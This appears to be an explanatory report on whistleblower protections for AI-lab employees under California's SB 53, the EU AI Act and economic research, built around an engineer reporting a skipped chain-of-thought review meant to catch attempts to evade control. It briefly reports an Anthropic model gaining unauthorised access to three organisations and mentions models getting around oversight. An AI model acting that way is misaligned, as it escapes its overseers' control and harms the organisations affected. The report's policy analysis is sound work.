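Frontier developers may not use a contract or policy to prevent covered employees from making either kind of report. A confidentiality agreement therefore can't lawfully stop a covered employee from telling the Attorney General about a dangerous training decision. This ban goes further than the SEC rule that OpenAI's exit agreements allegedly broke. But SB 53 does not mention former employees, who made many of the disclosures from 2024 to 2026.

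Large developers must also provide a "reasonable internal process" through which covered employees can report anonymously. The developer must give the employee who reported monthly updates on its investigation and any action it has taken in response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom an employee has accused.

This gives employees part of what the signatories of the right-to-warn letter asked for. But within a quarter, a company could finish a training run and release the model before its directors heard that staff had skipped a check.

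Anonymity may also fail to conceal who made a report. SB 53 does not explicitly forbid a company from trying to identify the person, and LawAI expects that companies will often be able to do so. If a report describes a reward function that six people have worked on, its content alone narrows the likely authors to those six.

LawAI also found that the act sets different standards for using the channel and for suing over retaliation. Employees may use the channel if they believe in good faith that they are reporting a danger or a violation, but to sue under the new provisions they need "reasonable cause" for that belief. Someone could therefore use the channel properly, lose their anonymity, be fired, and still have no claim under SB 53.

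### If the company retaliates

Suppose a company fires an engineer a month after she reports a skipped safety check, and says she broke its rules on sensitive information. In court, she must first show that her report was more likely than not a contributing factor in the firing. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have fired her anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. That standard is much higher, so the court should rule for the engineer if it finds the company's explanation only slightly more likely than not.

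This rule could matter in disputes like the one between OpenAI and its three researchers, but only if the employee had made a protected report.

The court can also order temporary relief while the case continues. When deciding this, it must consider whether the company's conduct would discourage other covered employees from using their rights. An employee who wins can recover reasonable legal fees.

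California's Labor Commissioner can fine an employer up to $10,000 for violating the whistleblower protections, according to LawAI. That is 0.002% of a year's revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, the minimum for a large developer. A large developer that fails to comply with its own framework faces a much larger penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A lawsuit from the employee is more likely to deter a company than the $10,000 fine, because damages could include lost pay and equity worth far more.

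### A skipped check, reported three ways

Suppose a large developer promises in its framework that staff will review a sample of each new model's chains of thought during reinforcement learning, to look for attempts to evade control. An engineer then finds from the logs that nobody did the review for the latest model.

If the engineer tells the Attorney General, the report is a protected disclosure whether or not the engineer is a covered employee, because the company has apparently failed to comply with its framework. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty. The engineer could probably hand over the logs as well, because federal law gives immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official solely to report a suspected violation of law.

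The engineer has the same protection when reporting to a manager, who may be able to order the missing review during the run but may also be the person who decided to skip it. Telling a teammate who has no authority to investigate or correct the problem would not qualify.

Talking to a journalist is the riskiest choice. LawAI notes that SB 53 does not explicitly protect public disclosure, even when danger is imminent. The company could fire the engineer for breaching confidentiality, and reporting to the Attorney General first would not protect a later conversation with the journalist. Saunders's hypothetical employee Eve, who talks to a journalist after the company ignores her report for 30 days, would be taking a serious legal risk in California.

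If a contractor found the same gap in the logs, the company could end the contract in response to any of the three disclosures, because Section 1102.5 and SB 53 protect only employees. A court might decide that someone who had worked full-time for one company for years was an employee, but few contractors would want to rely on that. Leaving out contractors matters a lot because developers often hire them to test models for dangerous behaviour. SB 53 doesn't protect outside evaluators either.

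If the framework never mentioned reviewing chains of thought, the company has broken no promise that SB 53 enforces, even if an employee believes that the review was essential.

| Who finds the skipped review | Report to the Attorney General or a manager | Report to a journalist |
|---|---|---|
| Any employee, if the framework promised the review | Protected | Not explicitly protected |
| A contractor, if the framework promised the review | Not protected, unless a court treats the contractor as an employee | Not protected |
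| An ordinary employee, if the framework never mentioned it | Protected only if the employee reasonably suspects some other violation | Not explicitly protected |
| A covered employee, if the framework never mentioned it | Also protected if the employee reasonably believes that skipping it created a catastrophic danger | Not explicitly protected |

### The company's own words set the limits

The engineer found the same gap in the logs in every version of the example. The legal position depended on the engineer's job and on whether the company had written the review into its framework.

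SB 53 requires a developer's framework to cover ten subjects, including how the developer assesses dangerous capabilities, uses outside evaluators, protects unreleased weights, and manages the risk that a model used inside the company will get around oversight. None of the ten requires a developer to describe its reward functions or promise to keep the chain of thought out of their inputs. A company could write that it "monitors training as appropriate", and an employee would struggle to show that it had broken this promise.

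This gives companies a reason to be vague. A precise commitment tells outsiders more, but staff can report a breach of it and the Attorney General can penalise the company. If OpenAI had made its 20% computing pledge in a framework under SB 53, for example, an employee with access to the compute budgets could have reported a shortfall to the state. The act doesn't reward companies for precise commitments, though they may still make them to satisfy customers or attract researchers.

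A company can also drop a commitment from its framework, but if the change is material, it must publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days. The public can then see that the commitment was removed, and an insider who knows when staff stopped doing a promised review could show whether they stopped before the framework changed.

The ban on false statements partly fills the gap. Suppose a company's framework doesn't mention the chain of thought, but the company announces elsewhere that it never trains on the chain of thought. If this is false, an employee could argue that the company has misled the public about how it manages catastrophic risk. The company would have a defence if the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable at the time. Anthropic and OpenAI both discovered such faults only after training, so an honest mistake is quite plausible.

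That defence becomes much weaker once somebody reports the fault internally. A company that repeats the claim after an engineer has shown it the logs can hardly say it didn't know. An internal report can therefore have legal consequences even if the public never sees it.

### Which developers the act covers

SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", meaning companies that have trained, or begun training, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Post-training counts toward the total, so a model that took 8 × 10^25 operations to pre-train and 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning would be over the threshold. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Only large developers have to publish a framework and provide the anonymous channel.

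In late January 2026, LawAI wrote that only OpenAI and xAI were publicly known to have crossed the computing threshold, and that only OpenAI was known to be a large developer. SpaceX acquired xAI the following month. SpaceX's revenue now counts towards xAI's total, so xAI is probably a large developer too.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Anthropic later clarified that this count includes post-training, according to the LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026).

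IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, most of this year's Claude models were trained with less than 10^26 FLOPs. It also reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said a lower threshold could bring more Claude models under regulation, which suggests that some already qualify. A commenter responding to backslashN guessed that the larger Mythos and Fable models had exceeded 10^26 operations but that several Opus models had not.

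A single model over the threshold makes Anthropic a frontier developer and gives its employees SB 53's whistleblower protections. But the act requires a framework only for models over the threshold. An engineer who found that Anthropic had skipped a promised check on a Claude model below the threshold might have no violation to report, even if that model was among the most capable in the world. A covered employee could still warn of a catastrophic danger from the model, because the protection for such warnings extends to all of a frontier developer's general-purpose models.

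McCandlish also said that relying on the computing threshold alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. Anthropic doesn't have its competitors' training figures, so OpenAI would have to confirm this.

Anthropic supported SB 53 and described the law's computing threshold of 10^26 as a starting point. Since June 2026 it has proposed lowering the threshold to 10^25, although it expects this to affect its own models more than most competitors'. The change would help whistleblowers by making more training decisions reportable. But companies usually keep their computing totals secret, so even with a lower threshold, an employee who can see only part of a project may not know whether the model is over it. By January 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions, taking into account whether outsiders can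 verify which companies the definitions cover.

### Devin Kim's lawsuit against xAI

Devin Kim joined xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, in April 2024. On 9 June 2026, he sued xAI and SpaceX in Santa Clara County, claiming that xAI had fired him for raising safety concerns. His lawsuit is the most detailed public test of California's whistleblower law at a frontier developer, but it doesn't rely on SB 53.

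Kim was well placed to know how xAI trained its models. According to *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026), written by his lawyers at Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight, he built a platform on which thousands of workers collected training data, and another that researchers used to analyse reinforcement learning experiments. He moved full-time to the safety team in July 2025.

Kim says he warned repeatedly that Grok could help people make bombs or biological weapons, and that he proposed training it to refuse dangerous questions. His supervisor, the xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba, allegedly replied that "AI safety is useless". Kim also studied how Grok treated different racial groups. He says he confirmed that the latest model systematically discriminated against some of them because of how xAI had initially trained it.

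In August 2025 Kim sent a written report on this to xAI's legal department, with a copy to Ba. Kim briefed Elon Musk on Friday 12 September and planned to present to the company's leaders the following week. Ba fired him on Monday 15 September, saying that the safety project was "not working out". Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser, objected during the meeting and later told Kim that Ba had kept changing the reason for the dismissal.

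Kim's main claim is under section 1102.5. He also claims retaliation under a related section of the Labor Code, wrongful discharge, unfair competition, and breach of an implied duty of good faith, alleging that xAI fired him partly to stop his equity from vesting. He makes no claim under SB 53, which became law two weeks after his dismissal.

Kim therefore has to show that he reasonably believed he was reporting illegal conduct. His lawyers cite a federal law against giving weapons instructions to someone known to intend violence, a California policy statement against discrimination in AI, and consumer protection law. A court may accept some of these, but they seem poorly suited to a complaint that a company was training its model carelessly.

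SB 53 would have helped Kim report the weapons risk but not the racial bias. As a member of the safety team, he would probably have been a covered employee, and he could have presented the weapons risk as a catastrophic danger without naming a law that xAI had broken. The act's definition of catastrophic risk does not cover racial bias, however serious, so he would still have needed to suspect a violation of some law to report it.

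The complaint is better evidence about training than most public warnings, but it is still one side's account. Kim's August report is especially useful because he wrote it before he had a dismissal to dispute, and his lawyers can demand a copy from xAI. Outsiders could test whether that version of Grok treated racial groups differently, if they still had access to it. Showing that training caused any difference would require xAI's data and experiment logs.

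Hendrycks could support Kim's account of the dismissal, but he is not an entirely independent witness. He co-founded the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that named Kim its president shortly before the lawsuit.

Reuters' *Musk's xAI accused of illegally firing engineer who raised safety concerns* (2026) reported on 10 June that xAI and SpaceX had not immediately responded to requests for comment. There is no publicly known ruling, and no publicly known response from either company since then.

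### No known reports under the act

Nobody has publicly identified an employee report made under SB 53. This is only weak evidence that there have been few, because the act exempts such reports from California's public records law. The Attorney General may pass them to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after considering the risks to trade secrets and security.

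The first official information should come in 2027, when the Attorney General must begin publishing an annual report on the employee disclosures the office has reviewed. The report will contain only anonymised totals and must leave out anything that would compromise an employee's confidentiality. Because the law covers so few companies, even saying that one disclosure concerned reinforcement learning might reveal too much. The totals could show whether employees use the law, but they are unlikely to show how any particular company trained a model.

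### Broader protection elsewhere in the United States

New York's general whistleblower law is broader than California's in two ways. According to LawAI, it protects contractors as well as employees, and it covers reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety even if nobody has broken the law. The danger can involve significant harm to a single person. In the example, both the contractor and the employee whose company never promised the review would have a better chance of protection in New York, although they would still have to explain why skipping the review was dangerous. Illinois has also protected employees who report such dangers since it amended its general whistleblower law in January 2025.

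Senator Charles Grassley introduced the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. As introduced, the bill would protect current and former employees and contractors nationwide who report a violation of federal law or a company's failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger from AI. It would cover reports made to regulators, to Congress or inside the company.

Such a law would make protection depend much less on the company's framework. An engineer would be protected for reporting that staff had skipped an important review, even if the company had never publicly promised to do it, and so would a contractor. The bill would not protect conversations with journalists in the same way, so the public would still depend on officials to investigate the claim and publish their findings.

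## The EU AI Office's reporting channel

In November 2025, the EU AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU AI Act, launched its Whistleblower Tool, a reporting channel for people who work in AI. *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025), by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), called it the first of its kind in the world, though AIWI had given some advice on drafting the tool's policies.

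### Who can use the tool

The AI Office's whistleblower tool is for people with a professional connection to a provider, the AI Act's term for a company that puts a model or AI system on the EU market. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) lists employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies. They can report suspected violations of the act, and the Commission also invited reports of other activities that could endanger "fundamental rights, health, or public trust". An engineer could therefore report a worrying training decision without knowing which article it broke, although the legal protection doesn't cover everything the Commission invited people to report.

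People can report anonymously in any official EU language and attach documents. The European Commission says a secure inbox lets them follow their report's progress and answer questions while remaining anonymous. According to Pingen, the AI Office promises to confirm receipt within seven working days and to say within 14 whether it can handle the case. It then has three months to explain what it has done, or six in exceptional cases. AIWI says only three staff members receive the reports, and that they need the whistleblower's consent to share identifying details with third parties. AIWI could not check how well this works in practice.

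Members of the public can use a separate complaints tool, but they must give their names and contact details. The European Commission does not accept complaints there about Articles 53 to 55 of the AI Act, which contain the main duties of companies that develop general-purpose models. Businesses that build products on another company's model can complain about those articles through a Commission form, which also requires identification. Someone who wants to report a training problem anonymously must therefore use the whistleblower tool, which requires a professional connection to the developer.

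### Questions for an anonymous source

Readers of an anonymous post usually can't question its author. Through a reporting channel that allows replies, an official could have asked whoever wrote the Llama 4 post which benchmark they meant, and asked whoever wrote the Pangu post for dates.

In the earlier example, an anonymous post left a 43% chance that a developer had skipped an oversight method. Suppose the AI Office asks the author which training run they mean, when it took place and how they know. Suppose also that the chance of getting an answer that fits records the office can check is 60% if the claim is true and 10% if it is false. A fitting answer would raise the probability that the claim is true to about 82%, while a poor answer or silence would lower it to 25%.

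The AI Office can also use the answers to ask the company better questions. A request for the settings of one grader on one run gives the company much less choice about what to send than a request for "documents about reward design".

A precise request from the AI Office might reveal the source. The Office could instead ask for every grader's settings from the same quarter, which would produce more paperwork but make the source harder to identify.

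### When legal protection began

Article 87 of the AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87*, applies the EU's Whistleblower Directive to reports of violations of the act. Under Article 113 of the *EU AI Act*, Article 87 applies from 2 August 2026, the act's general starting date. Some chapters have different dates, including the one on general-purpose models, which has applied since 2 August 2025.

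For a year, developers had duties under which staff who reported breaches had no automatic protection. The whistleblower tool was open for about eight months of that year. Pingen describes confidentiality as the main safeguard in the meantime.

Some reports already had protection because they also concerned product safety, consumer protection, privacy or information security. AIWI argued that the directive should already apply to the whole AI Act because the Act counted as product safety law. The Commission's position was narrower, and an employee who relied on AIWI's argument would have taken a considerable risk.

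Later amendments did not change the date the protection was due to start. The EU published the Digital Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), on 24 July 2026, nine days before that date. It postponed the main rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) changes several of the exceptions in Article 113 but does not change the general date or Article 87.

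Employees still depend partly on their own country's law, because an EU directive requires member states to pass national laws. If a national whistleblower law lists the EU rules it covers and omits the AI Act, an employer might argue that the law does not apply. Article 87 would be a strong counterargument, but an employee might have to make it in court.

### What the directive protects

To be protected under *Directive (EU) 2019/1937*, a person needs reasonable grounds to believe that the information they report is true and concerns a breach of a rule the directive covers. People who make an honest mistake are still protected, but member states must penalise those who knowingly report something false. A "breach" includes conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule, so an employee may be able to report a company that has followed only the rule's wording.

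An employee can report inside the company or go straight to an authority. Someone who reports to an EU body such as the AI Office has the same protection as someone who reports to a national authority. Someone who reports anonymously keeps the protection if the company later identifies them.

The directive also protects some disclosures to the public. Normally the employee must first have reported to an authority and received no appropriate response within three months, or six in some cases. They can go public sooner if they reasonably believe that there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, that reporting to the authority would risk retaliation, or that the authority is unlikely to deal with the problem. Saunders's hypothetical employee Eve reported only to her company before talking to a journalist, so she would have to rely on one of these exceptions, which SB 53 does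 not offer.

Employees may reveal trade secrets if they reasonably believe this is necessary to expose the breach, and if they did not commit a separate crime to obtain the information. An engineer could probably send the reward code that shows a fault, but would struggle to justify sending the company's whole code repository. Authorities may use the secrets only as needed to follow up on the report. No contract can waive these rights, so a confidentiality agreement like OpenAI's could not lawfully remove them.

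Unlike SB 53, the directive covers contractors, the staff of subcontractors and suppliers, former workers and job applicants. It also covers information about other organisations that a person deals with through work, so it could apply to an outside evaluator who discovers a breach at a developer.

Workers can also prove retaliation more easily under the directive than in California. Once they show that they made a report and suffered harm, the court must presume the harm was retaliation, and the employer has to prove it had good reasons. In California, the worker must first show that the report contributed to the dismissal.

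### An engineer in California

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the AI Act applies to companies that put general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever the companies are established. AIWI says that people outside the EU can use the AI Office's reporting tool, but that the EU whistleblower directive protects them from retaliation only if EU law governs their contracts.

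If two engineers at the same US company send the AI Office the same training log, the one who works in Dublin on an Irish contract can rely on the EU Whistleblower Directive, but the one who works in San Francisco on a Californian contract can't, even if the company trained the model there.

US law fills only part of this gap. California's general whistleblower law covers violations of federal, state and local rules, so it would not protect someone who reports a breach of the EU act alone. SB 53 also does not list the AI Office as a recipient for warnings about catastrophic risk. Federal immunity for revealing trade secrets applies to disclosures to US officials, so sending reward code to the AI Office is riskier than sending it to California's Attorney General. AIWI suggests that some US employees could qualify for SEC whistleblower protection if their information shows that a company misled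 its shareholders, but this requires a separate procedure and, ideally, a lawyer.

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI offers a little more protection. It lists, as one sign of a healthy risk culture, that a company does not retaliate against "any person" who gives authorities well-founded information about systemic risks. This wording has no geographical limit, so the AI Office could ask a signatory why it fired an engineer in San Francisco who had given authorities such information. But the engineer could not sue the company for breaking the code.

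For most Californian engineers, the main protection is therefore anonymity.

### What the AI Office can do with a tip

The AI Office's powers over general-purpose models all took effect on 2 August 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini (2026), it can now:

- request information and documents
- obtain access to a model and evaluate it
- require the company to correct a problem or reduce a risk
- in serious cases, request that the company restrict, withdraw or recall the model
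- impose a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher

A company with €20 billion in turnover could face a fine of €600 million, compared with SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation.

For a tip about training, the power to request documents is probably the most useful, because the best evidence is in the company's logs. An evaluation could also help, for example by testing whether a model can control its chain of thought much better than the company reported.

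The Digital Omnibus also allows the AI Office to enter a company's premises in the EU, copy its records and question its staff. These powers apply to certain AI systems, such as a chatbot that a company builds on its own model, not to the separate duties for models. An inspection of a chatbot might reveal facts about training, but the AI Office could not use these powers solely to investigate a training run.

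Companies have until 2 August 2027 to bring models they put on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 before the 2025 cutoff, so even a well-documented tip about how the company exposed that model's chain of thought might not yet reveal a breach.

Article 2(8), quoted by the Emerging Technology Observatory, excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. A company could therefore argue that the AI Office has no authority to investigate a tip about a training run until the model is released. After that, the company would have to document how it trained the model, and an earlier tip could become much more useful.

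The EU AI Act presumes that models trained with more than 10^25 operations pose systemic risk, which brings additional duties. The threshold in California's SB 53 is ten times higher, so the EU act is broader in this respect.

The AI Office also has limited staff to investigate tips. Days before enforcement began, its evaluation unit had 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The experts who led drafting of the code's safety chapter had wanted 100 people in its safety unit. According to Wilson Sonsini, the AI Office prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues" and use its formal powers if these don't resolve its concerns.

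### Showing that a model report is false

Companies that sign the code's safety chapter promise to give the AI Office a Model Report by the time they release a model. They can sometimes send an interim version first and the full report up to 15 business days later. The AI Office receives the report without redactions, unless national security law requires them. The public may get only a summary.

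The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires the company to provide a high-level description of the model's architecture, training method and data. The company must also include all evaluation results relevant to understanding the systemic risks, with at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation. It must report changes that could affect how well its safety measures work, such as the model's chain of thought becoming less legible to people.

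During the dispute over Astra, Constantin pointed out that under the code, developers file their reports on monitorability with the AI Office. The code also mentions new architectures that materially improve on the state of the art. If Astra's recurrent depth was such an improvement, the AI Office should have learned of it, even though OpenAI never plainly confirmed it in public.

An insider could help show that a report is false in several ways. The statements below are hypothetical.

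| Statement in the Model Report | What an insider could send | How the AI Office could check |
|---|---|---|
| No grader read the chain of thought | The grader's settings and the name of the training run | Ask for the run's logs and the record linking it to the released model |
| The model's reasoning is as easy to monitor as its predecessor's | The results of an internal test that the report left out | Ask for all such tests, then run one itself |
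| The model has not changed materially since release | A dated message about further post-training | Compare the version history with the report's date |

An insider can report to the AI Office without having seen the Model Report, which most engineers probably never will. An engineer who knows what the logs contain can tell the Office, which can compare that information with the company's account. This is an advantage over SB 53, under which an employee has to judge whether the company broke a promise in its published framework.

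The link between the run and the released model is easy to overlook. Developers run many experiments, and the first statement would not be false just because a grader read the chain of thought in an abandoned one.

A false statement may also be an honest mistake. But the code requires a company to update its report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the model's risks has been materially undermined. As under SB 53, an email showing when an engineer told managers about a fault would make it harder for the company to claim that the mistake was honest.

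Vague reports are harder to challenge, because a "high-level description" of training could be accurate without mentioning that graders had read the reasoning in 1.5% of episodes. But a tip could prompt the AI Office to ask about this directly, and an inaccurate answer to a formal request can itself lead to a fine.

Because the code is voluntary, an error in a Model Report does not automatically break the AI Act. The directive protects reports about breaches of law, and a broken voluntary promise might not qualify. An insider would therefore be safer explaining how the error relates to a duty in the act, such as the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks.

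### Use of the tool so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, said the office had asked about security, external evaluation and monitoring. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the office sent requests to both OpenAI and Anthropic after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient. The requests concerned the Hugging Face breach and a case in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations.

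Constantin (2026) noted in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers disagreed about whether the AI Act covers those incidents. Both incidents were already public, and there is no public evidence that a whistleblower prompted the requests.

The Commission has published no figures on how many people have used the tool. Its announcement *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) mentions the tool but not how many reports it has received. The directive requires member states to give the Commission yearly statistics on reports to their national authorities, but these statistics do not cover reports sent directly to the AI Office. Publishing the number of reports received each year, and how many led to a request for documents, would help potential whistleblowers judge whether using the tool is worth the risk.

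## What research on corporate whistleblowers shows

The public record of AI insiders is small and includes only people who spoke out, so it can't show how many others noticed a problem and kept quiet, or what would have changed their minds. Economists have studied these questions for longer in other industries, mostly using fraud cases and workplace safety complaints.

### Who brings fraud to light

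Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, examined alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. They started with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits and removed those that involved smaller or foreign companies, were dismissed, or settled for less than $3 million. This left 216 cases. They then searched about 800 news articles per case to find out who had first exposed the problem.

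The researchers did not always credit the person the press called the whistleblower. Sherron Watkins became famous as the Enron whistleblower, but they credited the Texas edition of The Wall Street Journal with starting the scandal.

Employees exposed 17% of the 152 cases that companies had not revealed themselves, more than any other group did. Auditors exposed about 10% and the SEC 7%. Employees have an advantage because they come across evidence in their normal work, while outsiders have to look for it. The true share may be higher, since some journalists may have had secret help from staff.

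But 17% is also low, because few frauds can happen without several employees knowing. One reason is that many employees have little financial incentive to report fraud. Under the US False Claims Act, someone who reports fraud against the federal government can collect 15% to 30% of what it recovers. Healthcare companies do a lot of business with the government, so their staff have the best chance of such a reward. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare and 14% of those in other industries. The successful claimants in the sample collected $46.7 million on average.

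Healthcare differs from other industries in more than its rewards, so the researchers also tested whether heavier regulation or flatter hierarchies could explain the gap. The gap remained after they controlled for both, but its exact size is uncertain because the sample contained only 27 cases of employee whistleblowing.

The study could include only frauds that somebody had exposed. The same three economists later estimated how many stay hidden. After the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, its former clients faced unusually close scrutiny, and more of their frauds came out. From that increase, the economists estimated that only about a third of corporate frauds come to light in normal times. If AI developers were similar, most cases would be unknown, but nobody has a comparable event from which to estimate the share.

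### What happens to people who report

Many employees in the fraud study hid their names (the paper gives both 37% and 45%). Of those named, 82% said their employer had fired them, pushed them out or significantly changed their duties. Dyck and colleagues point out that people who expected the worst treatment probably never reported, so the figures may understate the risk to a typical employee.

The 82% figure is based on employees' allegations, and some employers may have had other reasons for their actions. Of the cases with a named employee, 29% also involved a lawsuit for wrongful dismissal. The study could not establish whether these employers had punished a report or the employees had reported in revenge for losing their jobs. Outsiders have the same difficulty with the researchers OpenAI dismissed in 2026.

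Congress gave corporate whistleblowers new legal protection in 2002, but the researchers found no evidence that it affected how often employees exposed fraud. Their data ended only two years later, so the law may not have had time to work. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that California's SB 53 will produce many reports.

Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, looked at a wider range of misconduct with AI policy in mind. They drew 30 cases at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers, covering 1978 to 2020 and 15 industries, and spent one and a half to three hours researching each. Employers or others retaliated in 57% to 67% of the cases, depending on whether all the unclear cases are counted as retaliation.

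At least 87% of the whistleblowers seemed to have a moral motive, and money partly motivated 27%, even though rewards were rarely available. Half reported first to someone inside the organisation, but more than 80% made their last report to someone outside it.

Only 13% of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample were anonymous, but they warn against generalising from this, because a case is more likely to become famous when the whistleblower's identity is known. Their sample also left out people whose reports achieved nothing. It is better evidence of what whistleblowers go through than of how many there are.

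### Whether cheaper reporting brings worse reports

Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) used large increases in US unemployment benefits to test whether fear of losing a job prevents reports, which case studies can't show. With higher benefits, employees lose less income if they are fired, but their workplaces don't become more dangerous. A rise in complaints is therefore probably due to employees being less afraid of losing their jobs.

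Employees filed more safety complaints with the regulator after benefits went up. The regulator also found more violations and imposed more penalties, so at least some of the extra complaints had merit. The effect was concentrated in companies where retaliation was more likely, such as those with poor employee relations, as one would expect if fear had been keeping people quiet.

Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*, found that whistleblowers filed more lawsuits after appeals-court decisions made reporting under the False Claims Act more lucrative. The government also joined a larger share of the lawsuits and investigated for longer, which suggests that the extra lawsuits were not mostly opportunistic. Dyck and colleagues also found that a smaller share of shareholder lawsuits was frivolous in healthcare, where rewards are most available, than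 in other industries.

These results go against a common worry that protecting and rewarding whistleblowers attracts false accusations, for example from poor performers who expect to lose their jobs and want legal cover. But weak reports do exist. Two people sent more than 14,000 of the more than 24,000 whistleblower tips the SEC received in its 2024 fiscal year.

The SEC's whistleblower programme recovered more than $4 billion in penalties between 2010 and 2023, according to Beri and Baker. This total shows that some tips are very valuable, but not what share of tips are true. Regulators seldom publish that share, and it would be hard to define because officials may drop a true report for being minor or outside their powers.

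AIWI's *AI Companies*, a campaign page, cites a 2020 study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 US companies. Companies with more reports had fewer and smaller government fines and fewer major lawsuits. This may be because managers who hear about problems can fix them, or because well-run companies attract more reports.

Better protection for whistleblowers can be worthwhile even if it lowers the share of reports that are true. In the earlier example of 1,000 developers, 200 skipped an oversight method, and insiders made 60 true reports and 24 false ones. Suppose better protection raises the chance of a true report from 30% to 45% and doubles the chance of a false one to 6%. Insiders would then make 90 true reports and 48 false ones. The share that are true falls from 71% to 65%, but investigators learn of 30 more developers that skipped the method. They also have 24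 more false reports to check, which is manageable if checking means opening a log but much less so if it takes months.

### How acting on a tip can expose its source

A regulator that responds promptly to every report may end up receiving none. Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2013), in *Corruption, Intimidation and Whistleblowing*, explain why using a model with three players: a regulator that wants to stop misconduct, a company that may be committing it, and an employee who knows whether it is. The employee can tell the regulator but can't prove the claim, and the company can threaten to punish the employee if the regulator intervenes.

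Suppose only one engineer knows that her company skipped a safety check, and officials will inspect only if she reports it. The company threatens to fire her if an inspection happens. An inspection would prove that she had reported it, so she says nothing. No inspection follows, and the company never has to carry out its threat. The officials receive no complaints, just as they would if the company had done the check. The economists call this "silent corruption".

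Officials can remedy this by being less predictable. Suppose they inspect after 75% of reports and in 25% of years without a report. Suppose also that replacing the engineer would cost the company $3 million, and that before any inspection the company thought there was a 10% chance she would report.

| | Officials inspect only after a report | Officials are less predictable |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of inspection if she reports | 100% | 75% |
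| Chance of inspection if she stays silent | 0% | 25% |
| Chance that she reported, given an inspection | 100% | 25% |
| Expected yearly cost of the threat if she stays silent | $0 | $750,000 |

The 25% in the third row is the share of inspections that follow a report from her. There is a 7.5% chance that she reports and officials inspect (0.1 × 0.75), and a 22.5% chance that she stays silent and they inspect anyway (0.9 × 0.25). The total chance of an inspection is therefore 30%, and 7.5% is a quarter of that.

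In the last row, an inspection may happen even if the engineer keeps quiet. The company must then either fire her despite her loyalty or show that its threat was empty. If skipping the check is worth less than $750,000 a year, the company does better to drop the threat.

The drawback of this protection is that officials fail to act on a quarter of the reports and spend time inspecting companies that nobody has complained about. They also need to know how much unpredictability is enough. Chassang and Padró i Miquel suggest first getting people to complain, then increasing enforcement without making each intervention more revealing. In the example, officials could start by inspecting 3% of the time after a report and 1% of the time without one. An inspection is still three times as likely after a report, so it reveals no more about the engineer than it would at 75% and 25%. Once complaints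 arrive, officials can move up to those rates.

Random audits are one way to give whistleblowers cover. Muço (2019) asks in *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* whether they encourage reports by giving the source plausible deniability and a better chance of being heard.

However, unpredictable inspections hide only whether anyone reported. To avoid revealing what a report about training contained, officials would also have to keep their requests broad, as in the earlier example of the AI Office asking for every grader's settings.

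### What carries over to AI developers

Fraud is usually illegal and leaves a trail of payments. At least 90% of the whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied understood the general scope of the wrongdoing. When the wrongdoing was continuous, it typically lasted about three years. An engineer at an AI developer may see only one part of a training run that ends within months. AI whistleblowers are therefore likely to make honest mistakes more often, and their correct reports are more likely to arrive too late to change the run.

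AI insiders are also easier to identify. The median organisation in the 30 case studies had about 38,000 employees. In *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, a 2025 interview on the Cognitive Revolution podcast, AIWI founder Karl Koch guessed that a few thousand people worldwide are in a position to notice the most serious problems. Far fewer would know any particular fact about a training run.

The finding about unemployment benefits probably applies in principle to AI companies, but their employees can have far more money at stake. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign OpenAI's exit papers. A few hundred dollars a week would mean little to someone in his position. Most OpenAI staff can also be dismissed at will, as Transformer's *Can AI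 embrace whistleblowing?* notes, and could lose large future payouts. A closer equivalent to higher benefits would be a rule that lets dismissed whistleblowers keep the equity they were due to earn.

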